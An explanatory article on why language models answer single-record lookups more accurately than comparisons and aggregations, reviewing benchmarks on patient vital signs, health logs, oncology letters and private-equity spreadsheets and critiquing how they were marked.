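# Errors of language models in comparing numbers and aggregating records, and when people should check them

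## What separates a lookup from a comparison or an aggregation?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece should come next. People use these models to answer questions about records, such as the readings in a patient's chart, the rows of a ledger or a month of customer messages. Some answers are written in a single record, while others require ordering, counting or adding up several records. A spreadsheet handles both kinds of question equally easily, but language models do worse on the second kind in benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

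A lookup, also called retrieval or extraction in research papers, is a question whose answer is a single value stated in one record. A comparison requires ordering values or testing them against a threshold, as in finding the highest reading or the first below 100. An aggregation combines many records into one result, such as a count, total, average or median.

### How records reach the model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Models differ in how they split numbers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 treat 578 as a single token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split it into 5, 7 and 8 (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026). Models also write one token at a time,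 so Llama 3 has to produce all three digits at once, whereas Qwen 2 can produce the 5 first and then the 7. Even models like Llama 3 split longer numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and the latest open-source GPT models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, so a seven-digit ledger amount takes at least three tokens.

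A model works from its context, which includes the question, the records that come with it, and any earlier conversation. The context window is the most text the model can take in. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own response towards that limit and gives a maximum of a million tokens. At 3.5 characters a token, that would hold about 35,000 records of a hundred characters each, so a model that miscounts fifty rows had room for all of them.

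### Six blood-pressure readings

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) six times and records, in order, 128, 119, 142, 97, 88 and 135. Suppose also that a model reads the fourth value, 97, as 107 and makes no other mistakes.

| Question | Operation | Correct answer | Answer with 97 misread as 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the third reading? | Lookup | 142 | 142 |
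| Which reading was the first below 100? | Comparison | The fourth | The fifth |
| How many readings were above 130? | Aggregation (count) | 2 | 2 |
| What was the mean reading? | Aggregation (average) | 118.2 | 119.8 |

The lookup is still correct because it depends only on the third record, so misreading another value can't affect it. A lookup of the fourth reading would have failed. The comparison is wrong because the fourth reading, 97, was misread as 107, which is not below 100, so the search continues to 88. The count happens to be correct because 97 and 107 are both below 130, but a count of readings below 100 would have dropped from two to one. The mean has no threshold, so the misreading changes it. The total rises from 709 to 719, which raises the mean of the six readings by about 1.7. The median stays at 123.5 because the two middle values are still 119 and 128.

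In general, a lookup depends on one record, while a comparison or an aggregation may depend on all of them. Finding the highest reading in a list, for example, requires checking every reading. Some comparisons require only part of the list. If the fourth reading is the first one below 100, someone searching for the first reading below 100 can stop there, and misreading the sixth would not change the answer.

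Misreading a value is only one possible error. If the model skips the 97, the remaining readings total 612, which gives a mean of 122.4 over five readings, or 102 if the model still divides by six. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar distinction between "representational grounding", which is mapping a written number to the right quantity, and "procedural grounding", which is carrying out the arithmetic correctly. A model can read all six values correctly and still lose track of which ones it has added.

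The length of a list affects each operation differently. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) sorts tasks by how the work grows with the input. When the task is to find one phrase in unrelated text, the phrase stays the same size however long the text becomes. When the answer depends on almost every line, the work grows in proportion to the number of lines. The work grows faster still for questions about pairs of entries, since six readings make 15 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. A lookup in a longer chart involves more text to search but still only one value to report, while a total can go wrong at each added row.

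### What papers mean by "comparison"

The research literature uses "comparison" for two tasks. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) asks a model which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Both numbers are in the question, so the model doesn't have to find them. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) uses patients' vital signs and asks when a measurement first passed a threshold, or when it was highest or lowest. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines comparison as judging whether one value is greater than, less than or equal to another. Yet one of its sample questions requires the model to search a list for the position of the smallest number between positions 20 and 80.

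Finding the lowest of six readings takes five judgements about which of two numbers is lower, and the model has to keep track of the lowest value so far and where it appeared. A model could rank any two numbers correctly and still name the wrong reading, because it skipped one or attached the right value to the wrong time. Results on pairs therefore do not show how well a model will do on a chart. It is safer to call judging two given numbers "pairwise comparison" and keep "comparison" for finding the record that meets a condition among many.

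Other labels also differ between papers, so two scores for "retrieval" or "aggregation" may measure rather different tasks. Li and colleagues classify as retrieval a question that asks on which date the dew point first dropped below 9.15°C, which is a comparison by the definitions of Nguyen and colleagues. Even a request for "the third reading" requires counting to three; Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by asking for the value at a stated time. Their aggregation questions are all counts of records that satisfy a condition, sometimes after a calculation on each record, whereas the "summary" category of Li and colleagues also includes totals and averages.

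They may also rest on different marking. Nguyen and colleagues use exact match, which accepts only the precise correct answer, after a program pulls the number out of the reply and drops a trailing ".0", so "142.0 mmHg" counts as 142. If the answer key holds 118.17, a reply of 118.2 fails, and a count that is off by one scores no better than a count that is off by fifty. Li and colleagues use multiple choice for their questions on number lists, share prices and weather, where a random guess is right one time in eight. Neither method checks the working, so a model that misread 97 as 107 and 88 as 78 would get full marks for the correct mean, because the errors cancel.

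### Direct answers and answers through a program

The simplest way for a model to answer is to write the result directly from the records in its context. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, answering in a single pass leaves no room for scratch work, checking, or a change of approach partway through. In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate working before it answers. For the mean of the six readings, it might write the running totals 128, 247, 389, 486, 574 and 709, then divide by six. Anthropic's example is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which the model finds through three divisions with remainders. On several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2, users cannot turn the mode off, and they see at most a summary of the working.

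Reasoning of this kind is still direct answering. The model generates each partial sum as text, and an error in one carries into the later ones.

With code execution, the model writes a program or a database query, a computer runs it, and the model reports the result. The computer will add 128 and 119 correctly every time, but the program still has to test the right condition (above 130, or 130 and above) and receive the right data. In one example in Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the user types ten numbers into the request, and the model has to copy them into its program. If the model copied 97 as 107, the program would correctly calculate the mean of the wrong numbers. In another example, the user uploads a file, and the program can read the values from it without the model copying them.

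Zhang and colleagues take the separation further by storing the entire input as a variable in a programming environment. The model starts with little more than the input's length and a short opening extract, and writes code to examine the rest. The code can also send slices of the input to further model calls, which is useful when the records are prose and a model has to interpret each one before a program can count it.

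A model that can run code does not always do so. Anthropic says Claude first evaluates whether code would help, then runs it for data analysis and for calculations with large numbers or many steps, and answers simple arithmetic directly. Claude might handle the mean of six readings either way. Someone who needs to know how a figure was calculated has to look for the code that produced it, or ask for code in the request, which Anthropic advises for borderline cases.

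### Why a model can prove theorems and miscount a list

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Claude's help, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). A model capable of this can still miscount the rows of a table, partly because the two tasks draw on different abilities. Ni distinguishes mathematics, which involves abstract reasoning, logic and proof, from numeracy, the ability to read, compare and manipulate quantities. A long proof about the zeros of a function may never require counting two hundred entries.

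The larger difference is in checking. A search for a proof can fail many times and still succeed, provided that a correct proof can be recognised when it is found. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude did not prove it but raised the proportion of the zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The test for Alpöge's proof was Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, using two independent tools to confirm that it establishes the right statement and several separate checkers to confirm that the reasoning is valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*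 (2026) reports a machine check of all 175,187 modules of the proof, with no rejections.

A count that a model writes straight into a reply goes through no such check. "Two readings were above 130" and "three readings were above 130" are equally fluent, so the wording doesn't show which is wrong. A model that can help prove a famous conjecture can certainly write a one-line program to count the readings, but its success with the proof doesn't guarantee that it will write that program when a user asks for a count.

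The argument also doesn't show that the strongest models of late 2026 miscount. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from February 2026, describes the performance of AI systems as "jagged", with gold-medal results on olympiad mathematics alongside failures at some seemingly simple tasks. When performance is this uneven, a model's record on one kind of task is poor evidence about another, and the only way to learn how often a model miscounts is to give it lists to count.

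## How much worse do models do on patient records?

In April 2026, Nguyen and colleagues released ClinicNumRobBench, a benchmark of lookup, comparison and aggregation (counting) questions about the same patients' vital signs. When the readings were supplied as structured data, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered 100% of lookups correctly, 95.3% of comparisons and 82.6% of aggregations. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months later, scored 100%, 86.7% and 78.6%. Both models did worse when the same readings were worded like clinical notes.

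### Vital signs from 200 patients

The readings come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 200 emergency patients across ages and genders, each with 1 to 50 records. Each record gives the time, the patient's age and gender, a pain level, and five vital signs: temperature, heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure.

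Nguyen and colleagues then wrote 42 question templates and filled them with times, vital signs and thresholds from each patient's chart. Six templates are lookups, such as the heart rate at a stated time. Ten ask for arithmetic on one or two records, such as the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure. Another 23 are comparisons, and only three are aggregations, all counts. A program computed every correct answer from the underlying data. The researchers prompted the models to work step by step and finish with a short answer, and they mention no calculator or code.

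Each chart came in three formats. The structured format lists named fields and values, and the fixed format writes every record using the same sentence template. To make the note-style format, Nguyen and colleagues started with 180,000 public patient notes. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find the vital signs in the notes with many numbers, and kept 2,300 that mentioned all five. They then replaced the original values with MIMIC-IV readings, so one record might read like a discharge summary and the next like a line of abbreviations. A note-style chart averages 1,480 tokens, compared with 745 for the structured format and 551 for the fixed format.

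The table gives results for six of the 17 models. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers on structured records, then on note-style text. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Lookup | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96.3 | 96.7 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 83.0 | 82.6 → 71.6 |
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98.8 | 97.3 → 93.5 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 62.2 |
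| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6 → 96.3 | 96.0 → 92.2 | 93.7 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3 (8B), reasoning mode | 100 → 87.9 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 94.3 → 77.3 | 76.6 → 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 100 → 92.1 | 79.2 → 73.0 | 63.5 → 40.5 | 41.8 → 30.9 |
| MedGemma (4B) | 97.5 → 90.8 | 71.3 → 68.8 | 1.6 → 1.8 | 15.9 → 15.4 |

The top four models in the table got at least 96% of calculations right on structured records, so they can subtract one pressure from another. They do worst when they have to go through the whole chart. GPT-4.1-mini miscounted on 35 of 201 questions with structured records, and on 57 with note-style text.

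Some of those wrong counts may come from errors in deciding which records to count. One template is for counting how many times the patient had tachycardia, a fast heart rate, but as printed it includes no threshold, so the model has to choose one. A reading of exactly 100 beats a minute might or might not qualify. The other two conditions, mean arterial pressure above 100 and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) above 0.7, require a calculation on every record before counting. Mean arterial pressure takes three steps to calculate, and on note-style text GPT-4.1-mini got 88.5% of three-step calculations right, compared with 96.5% of one-step calculations.

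### Missing questions, ties and timestamps

Nguyen and colleagues give a total of 1,624 questions, but their categories (240 lookups, 600 calculations, 383 comparisons and 201 aggregations) add up to 1,424, so either the total is wrong or 200 questions are unaccounted for. The version they published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 also gives the larger figure. The scores fit the category sizes. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini's 95.3% on comparison is 365 out of 383, and its 82.6% on aggregation is 166 out of 201. An addition error seems the most likely explanation, and it would not affect the percentages.

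GPT-5's comparison scores are harder to explain. It has one score for each of the three formats, and none corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 383. Perhaps some of its answers were missing, or perhaps Nguyen and colleagues averaged its results differently. They also leave GPT-5 out of their breakdown by type of comparison, so it's unclear which questions it got wrong. These scores don't establish that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4.1-mini at reading charts. On aggregation, where the scores do correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, the two models differ by only eight questions.

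Ties may also have lowered the comparison scores. Oxygen saturation often reaches 100% in several records, so "when was it highest?" can have several right answers. The answer key has only one timestamp, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no rule for ties. The percentages imply that 17 of GPT-4.1-mini's 18 wrong answers on structured charts were about when a value was highest or lowest. Qwen3 in its reasoning mode had the same scores on those two types of question, 89.6% and 92.7%. The two models are unrelated, but they could well have lost marks on the same ambiguous questions.

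Timestamps create a different problem for the weakest models. To count as correct, a comparison answer has to match the key's date and time exactly, in the order year, month, day, hour and minute. The models are prompted for a "short and direct answer" but aren't given a date format. Nguyen and colleagues describe an allowance for numbers but none for dates written differently, and they don't report in their appendix how many answers failed because of formatting.

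MedGemma answered six of 383 comparison questions correctly, or 1.6%. No chart has more than 50 records, so picking a timestamp at random would give the right answer at least 2% of the time. MedGemma did worse than that, although it scored 97.5% on lookups, which also require finding a record by its time. Quite possibly it often gave the reading instead of the time, or wrote the date in another form. Its comparison score is therefore poor evidence that it cannot compare readings, as is the 2.4% scored by Meditron3-Llama, another medical model.

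### The first reading below a threshold

Nguyen and colleagues report that nearly all models had the most trouble with questions about the first time a value dropped below a threshold. They suggest that this is because a model has to track both the order of the records and the direction of the inequality. Llama 3.1 (8B), for example, got 21% of these questions right in the fixed format, compared with 47% of questions about the highest value.

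Nine of the 14 models in the breakdown did worst on this type of question, which is fewer than "nearly all." GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 in reasoning mode answered every one of these questions correctly in the fixed format, so the difficulty seems limited to weaker models. However, GPT-4.1-mini fell to 85% on the same questions in note-style text. Ties can't explain that drop, because only one reading can be the first below a threshold.

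### Why notes are harder than tables

To find out what makes notes difficult, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the fixed sentences, changed one feature at a time, and repeated the counting questions. Changing the order of the vital signs or the punctuation between them usually made little difference. Abbreviating the names ("HR" for heart rate) and leaving out the units lowered scores more, at least for small models. With both changes, Gemma 3 (4B) fell from 43.8% to 30.8% and Phi-3.5-mini from 59.7% to 44.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that full names and units both help a model match a number to the right vital sign, and that it struggles when both are missing.

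GPT-4.1-mini's score fell only three points in this test, from 82.1% to 79.2%. It scored 71.6% on full note-style charts, so abbreviations and missing units account for less than a third of its loss. Nguyen and colleagues advise clinicians to write out units and avoid omitting them alongside abbreviations, but this may help most with models that hospitals shouldn't use for counts. The rest of GPT-4.1-mini's loss could come from the notes' greater length, wording that changes with every record, or mistakes in the notes.

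The notes may contain mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 of their conversions by hand and found 96% correct. They do not specify whether each conversion was a single record or a patient's whole chart. If it was a single record, a whole chart is more likely to contain a fault. A record in the fixed format takes roughly 60 tokens, so the average chart probably has about nine records. At a 4% fault rate, the chance that at least one of the nine is faulty is 1 − 0.96⁹, or 31%.

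Most of those faults would not change the answer. A wrong temperature has no effect on a question about heart rate. If each fault affects one of the five vital signs, the relevant value is wrong in about 0.8% of records, which gives a 7% chance of at least one relevant fault in nine records. Even a wrong heart rate may not change the answer. If a record shows 82 instead of 88, the count of readings above 100 stays the same.

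The lookup scores support the lower estimate. GPT-5 scored only 1.25 points lower on lookups with note-style text, a difference of three questions out of 240. It could hardly have done so well if many of the requested values were wrong. Its scores fell by 14.5 points on comparison and 16.4 on aggregation. Faulty conversions could explain perhaps several points of those losses, but probably not most of them. Rerunning the questions on a few dozen hand-corrected charts would show how much they explain.

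### Medical versions of general models

Developers often make a medical model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on medical material. In several cases, the medical version did worse on patient records than its base model. On comparison, MedGemma scored 1.6%, while its base, Gemma 3, scored 63.5%. The format of the answers may explain much of that gap. Aggregation is a better test because the answer is a count, given as a plain whole number. On that task, MedGemma scored 15.9% and Gemma 3 scored 41.8%.

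MediPhi fell even further behind its base model, Phi-3.5-mini, scoring 22.0% against 75.8% on arithmetic and 15.9% against 55.2% on aggregation. However, Nguyen and colleagues list the base model as running in a reasoning mode and MediPhi without one, so fine-tuning may not be the only difference between them. Meditron3-Qwen2.5 lost 31 points on comparison and ten on aggregation.

Two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and UltraMedical, outperformed Llama 3.1 (8B), the model both were built on. With structured records, Llama 3.1 scored 18.4% on comparison and 15.9% on aggregation, while HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 49.6% and 35.3%, and UltraMedical 27.2% and 31.3%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gains to training on worked reasoning, which seems plausible, although the base model's low scores left plenty of room for improvement. Both medical models were also more sensitive to format than Llama 3.1.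 On note-style text, HuatuoGPT-o1's comparison score dropped to 27.9%, barely above Llama 3.1's 25.5%.

All the medical models in the study have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what medical training would do to a much larger model. They are still a good reason to test a model on counts before trusting it because it is labeled medical.

### A month of sleep, steps and meals

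*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers health records other than hospital charts. Its 22,573 questions draw on about a month of diet, sleep, activity and mood records from 100 people. As in the clinical benchmark, programs computed the correct answers, but the marking was more lenient. A number counted as correct if it was within one of the true value, for values up to 14, or within about 0.5% for larger values.

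Models were much less accurate at computing a statistic over many days than at finding a single fact. When Tian and colleagues put the records directly into the prompt, GPT-4o (from 2024) answered 69.8% of fact questions correctly but only 15.6% of questions about aggregated statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 59.7% and 9.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku 45.7% and 7.0%. Larger models improved much more on facts than on statistics. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the fact score from 19.4% to 65.5%, but the statistics score only from 5.2% to 9.8%.

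The weakness is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Tian and colleagues limited every model's context to 4,096 tokens, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the 13 they tested, has a context window of about a million. They also limited direct answers to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for working. An answer giving the average sleep duration for each day of last week may need more than that just to list the seven dates and values. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on questions with conditions, such as a threshold that a day's reading had to exceed, so it could answer some questions that involved several records. Some of its failures on statistics may have occurred because the data or the answer was cut off.

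For the most recent models, Tian and colleagues report only overall scores, without separate results for facts and statistics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, answering 58.9% of all questions correctly under direct prompting.

They also built an agent, a system in which a model works in several steps and calls other programs. Their agent, LifeAgent, splits a question into parts, fetches the relevant records from a database and leaves the calculations to ordinary code. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with the types of question that had proved hardest:

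| Questions | Direct prompting | Model writes one database query | LifeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated statistics | 5.2% | 17.4% | 24.7% |
| Numeric comparison | 24.4% | 12.3% | 40.2% |
| Answers with several items | 0.4% | 3.0% | 32.3% |

The agent did better on all three, but it still got three out of four aggregated statistics wrong. Part of its advantage may come from working in several steps, whereas direct prompting had a single reply of 32 tokens. Tian and colleagues tested the agent's parts by removing them one at a time on questions that drew on all four kinds of record. The full agent scored 52.8%. It scored 43.7% without the calculation tools and 38.8% without the step that splits up the question, so the splitting step, which decides what to calculate, contributed more than the tools.

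The results for database queries support the same conclusion. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of questions about aggregated statistics correctly when its query had returned all the necessary data. Over all such questions, including those where the query failed or returned too little, it answered 26.5% correctly.

### Counting patients across oncology letters

The questions so far concern readings that are already numbers in a table or sentence, but a hospital may also want to count patients whose details are scattered through letters. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (May, Greß and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this task with 240 invented letters about patients with advanced lung cancer. Other language models wrote the letters based on 14 facts that the researchers had chosen for each patient. The letters ranged from about 110 to 3,150 words.

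On 40 letters, Gemini extracted the 14 facts per patient with 99.5% accuracy in under four minutes. A person took more than two hours and reached 98.0%. On all 240 letters, Gemini's accuracy stayed above 98% for most of the facts.

May and colleagues then asked five counting questions without first building a table. Three involved one condition, such as how many patients had brain metastases at diagnosis. The other two combined two or three conditions, such as how many women had a mutation in the EGFR gene. The researchers ran each question 12 times on sets of between 40 and 240 letters. Gemini's counts were usually exact for 40 or 60 letters. Exact counts became less common as the number of letters approached 240, especially for the questions that combined conditions.

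May and colleagues report that the errors were small, with a relative deviation that rarely exceeded 1.5%. But they define relative deviation inconsistently. In the methods section they divide the error by the number of letters, while in the results and figure caption they divide it by the correct count. Suppose that 20 of 240 patients meet a condition. By the first definition, a deviation of 1.5% is 3.6 patients, or 18% of the correct count. By the second, it is 0.3 of a patient on average, so at least seven runs in ten would have to be exact. A researcher estimating how common a mutation is might accept either error, but someone deciding whether a trial has enough eligible patients might not.

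Given the extraction results, we would expect small errors. If Gemini misjudges 1% of letters, it will get two or three wrong out of 240, and some of those mistakes will cancel out. The count will often be wrong even though it reads nearly every letter correctly.

Gemini did well on the same letters when it extracted the data into a table and wrote a program for a person to run. The survival curves for 160 patients were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones. In a subgroup with certain mutations, the median time before the cancer progressed came out at 26 months instead of 28. Gemini did less well when May and colleagues asked it to propose a new hypothesis and justify it from the letters. The data fully supported all five of its justifications when it was given 80 letters, but only one of five when it was given 160.

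May and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because real records contain contradictions and private shorthand that invented letters lack. To test this, they added a typing error, a contradiction and a gap to each of 40 letters. The typing errors did not affect extraction, but the contradictions and gaps made it considerably less accurate until a person resolved the problems Gemini had flagged.

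### Long medical files in late 2026

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark *MLCR-AA* does test them, although it measures more than numerical skill. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs it with questions from Wisedocs, a company that processes medical records for insurance claims. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each.

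The benchmark in Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* (August 2026) has 60 private questions, each asked three times, about ten invented cases. Each case is 25,000 to 64,000 tokens long and contains 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits. A panel of three language models judges whether an answer contains anything false and whether it leaves out anything important. An answer has to pass both checks, and it fails automatically if it is more than five times as long as the reference answer.

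Omissions cause most of the failures. GPT-6.2 Sol had the best accuracy, with no false statements in 98.9% of its answers, but the best result on completeness was 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. A typical question is what a series of surgical consultations suggests about why an operation became less likely. An answer in which every number is correct could fail because it leaves out one consultation, so a pass rate of 43.9% doesn't mean the model miscounts more than half the time.

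The scores also depend heavily on the judges. Before Wisedocs revised the marking instructions, two of the judges agreed on accuracy in only 12.9% of a sample. Afterwards, they agreed in 62.3%. In August, the top pass rate was 64.4%, from the older Claude Fable 5. A change in the questions or the marking seems a more likely explanation for the drop than models becoming so much worse in three months, so the two sets of scores should not be compared.

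Wisedocs' original set does include questions much closer to a count or a comparison. *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*, from June 2026, sorts the questions into six levels of difficulty. The third level includes counting the visits to each kind of specialist, which requires classifying every visit, and finding the longest gap in treatment, which requires calculating the interval between every pair of consecutive visits. Most of the 11 models tested did well at this level with reasoning turned on, and adding irrelevant forms to the files reduced accuracy only slightly. But MLCR-AA's questions come from the fourth to sixth levels. The third level also mixes counts with questions about how two doctors disagreed, so its scores do not show how often a model gets a count right.

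## How much worse do they do on financial tables and public statistics?

The gap is similar on financial spreadsheets. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on questions about private-equity funds. The best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last two in reasoning mode. They answered 93.6% of lookups correctly, 76.2% of aggregations, 66.7% of counts, and only 33.3% of questions that called for a median of ratios. All three models came out between December 2025 and February 2026.

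### Twenty-four private-equity spreadsheets

A private-equity fund buys companies, or stakes in them, and sells them some years later. A manager raising money shows investors a spreadsheet of past purchases, with a row for each company and columns for dates, prices, debt and earnings. These spreadsheets are confidential, so Ravnik and colleagues copied the layouts of eight real ones and filled them with invented companies and altered figures. They also made two variants of each, dropping about a third of the rows and changing the layout. The smallest of the 24 files lists about 22 companies in three funds, and the largest lists 152 companies in eight funds.

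Software converted each workbook to comma-separated text. The model received the full text with one question and a request for "direct, concise answers". There were 16 question templates, three of which name a particular company or fund. Ravnik and colleagues filled in each of those templates three times, which gives up to 22 questions per file and a total of 501 per model. A program computed the correct answers from clean tables that the researchers had extracted by hand. The models did not use code, an approach Ravnik and colleagues leave to future studies.

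In the table, EBITDA means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and an unrealized investment is a company the fund has not yet sold.

| Category | Example | Questions per model | All ten | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Is this company realized or unrealized? | 187 | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| List extraction | List all companies in the newest fund | 20 | 85.5% | 93.3% |
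| Filtering | Which funds have unrealized investments? | 23 | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Sorting | List all companies by EBITDA at entry | 24 | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Aggregation | What is the total unrealized capital per fund? | 178 | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many companies are in each fund? | 46 | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Complex aggregation | What is the median ratio of net debt to EBITDA? | 23 | 19.6% | 33.3% |

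Ravnik and colleagues class "How many funds are there?" and "Which fund is the latest?" as lookups, but the first is a count and the second is a comparison. Even the top models reached only 83% on the count. Four of the top five scored 100% on a true lookup, which asks for a named company's enterprise value (its price including debt) when the fund bought it. The gap between lookup and aggregation is therefore probably wider than the table suggests. Three of the six aggregation templates ask for a highest value or a latest date, so the 76.2% does not measure how well the models add up a column.

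Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 82.4%, or about one error in six questions. Lookups made up 37% of the questions, and without them the best three models drop from 81.0% to 73.6%. An analyst who mostly wants totals by fund would therefore see more errors than they would expect from the overall score. Ravnik and colleagues say, based on industry experience and not a survey, that practitioners typically expect about 97% accuracy from automated work.

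Five of the six researchers work for Qubera, a Zurich firm in this business, which may have a commercial interest in showing that a general model is not enough. But the reported scores are consistent, since every category score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers and the categories add up to the overall scores.

### Eight figures in one answer

Five of the templates, including both counting templates, ask for something about every fund at once. If a model gets each fund's figure right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all the figures right for eight funds is 0.95⁸, or 66%. A model could therefore be slightly more reliable on each fund's count than on the lookups in the table and still give a fully correct answer only about two-thirds of the time.

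How much this lowered the scores depends on the marking, which had three stages. A program first accepted a per-fund answer if at least 95% of its figures matched the key, which for eight funds means all of them. If the answer failed, a second pass accepted it if at least 75% matched, or six out of eight. Under that rule, the model in the example would pass 99% of the time instead of 66%. If neither pass was conclusive, a language model marked the answer, as happened with about half of the numerical and per-fund answers. Ravnik and colleagues don't say how many wrong figures the language model could accept.

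The counting score gives a rough idea of the accuracy per count. For a file with six funds, close to the average of 5.5, a score of 66.7% implies that each count was right 93.5% of the time if all six had to be right, but only about 80% of the time if the marking allowed one miss. The first figure is almost exactly the lookup score, so these models may count one fund's companies as accurately as they look up a figure, or their accuracy may be 13 points lower. These estimates also assume that errors are independent, but a model that puts the boundary between two funds one row too low will get both counts wrong.

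The 75% rule is also stricter for a file with very few funds. Three correct figures are enough with four funds, but all three must be correct with three funds, because two out of three is only 67%. A model that gets each figure right 95% of the time would pass 99% of the time with four funds and 86% with three. This may partly explain why the ten models averaged 56.8% on the original three-fund file, which has only 34 companies, but 70.7% on a file with 114 companies in six funds.

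Strict marking of multi-part answers also helps explain a September 2026 headline that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), for which Saturn, a company that sells AI to financial advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. An answer failed unless it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were omissions (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The easiest questions needed no calculation, but their average pass rate was only 54%. The hard questions, which combined precise figures with interacting tax rules, had a pass rate of 12%. The results therefore don't separate calculation from knowledge of the rules, and the 57% is not evidence of how well models aggregate records.

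### Rounding, sorting and the median

In other respects, Ravnik and colleagues marked generously, accepting any number within 5% of the true value. If a fund's total was $400 million, an answer of $381 million would pass. They did this because models round differently from the answer key. This makes sense for a ratio, since 1.1 and 1.14 differ by nearly 4%, but less so for a total or a count. A count that is one too high passes whenever the true number is above 20, and the funds in the largest file have 19 companies on average. The patient-record benchmark requires an exact match, so both the $381 million total and the count that is one too high would be marked wrong there. Ravnik and colleagues warn that a 5% error in a valuation could misrepresent millions.

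Ravnik and colleagues conclude that models can identify what belongs in a list but struggle to put it in order, because the ten models scored 85.5% on listing the newest fund's companies but 37.5% on sorting. However, the sorting question covers every company in the file, up to 152, while the other covers a single fund, so some of the difference may come from companies that the models left out of the longer list. The sorting score is also hard to interpret because the marking program ignored the order of lists, so an answer with the right companies in the wrong order could pass. This probably affected a minority of answers, since language models judged 73% of all list answers and could have checked the order.

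Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, judged 2,332 answers, just under half of the total. They agreed on 93.1% of these, and the researchers settled the other 161 by hand. The researchers don't mention checking by hand the answers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared would have gone uncorrected.

The lowest score in the table comes from a single template, which each model answered 23 times. The model has to divide each company's net debt by its EBITDA, put the ratios in order and find the middle one. The wording may have lowered the scores, because "median net debt/EBITDA for all funds" could mean one median overall or one for each fund. The best model got 11 of the 23 right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 67%. The true uncertainty is larger, since the files are all versions of eight originals. The models clearly did badly on this question,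 but the result is a poor estimate of how they would do on medians in general.

### The largest file

The ten models averaged 48.6% on the largest file, which has 152 companies in eight funds, and 86.2% on the easiest, which has about 59 companies in five funds. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 55% on the largest file, compared with about 80% overall. Ravnik and colleagues call this file the hardest and describe the pattern of difficulty as consistent across all ten models, but their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 82% on it, the same as its overall average. The file has 22 questions, so the difference between 82% and 55% is six answers, and some of that could be luck.

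Across all the files, the best three models lost about 0.23 percentage points for every thousand characters of text. At that rate, they would score 22 points lower on the largest file, which has 108,000 characters, than on one with 13,000. But length accounted for only 30% of the variation between files.

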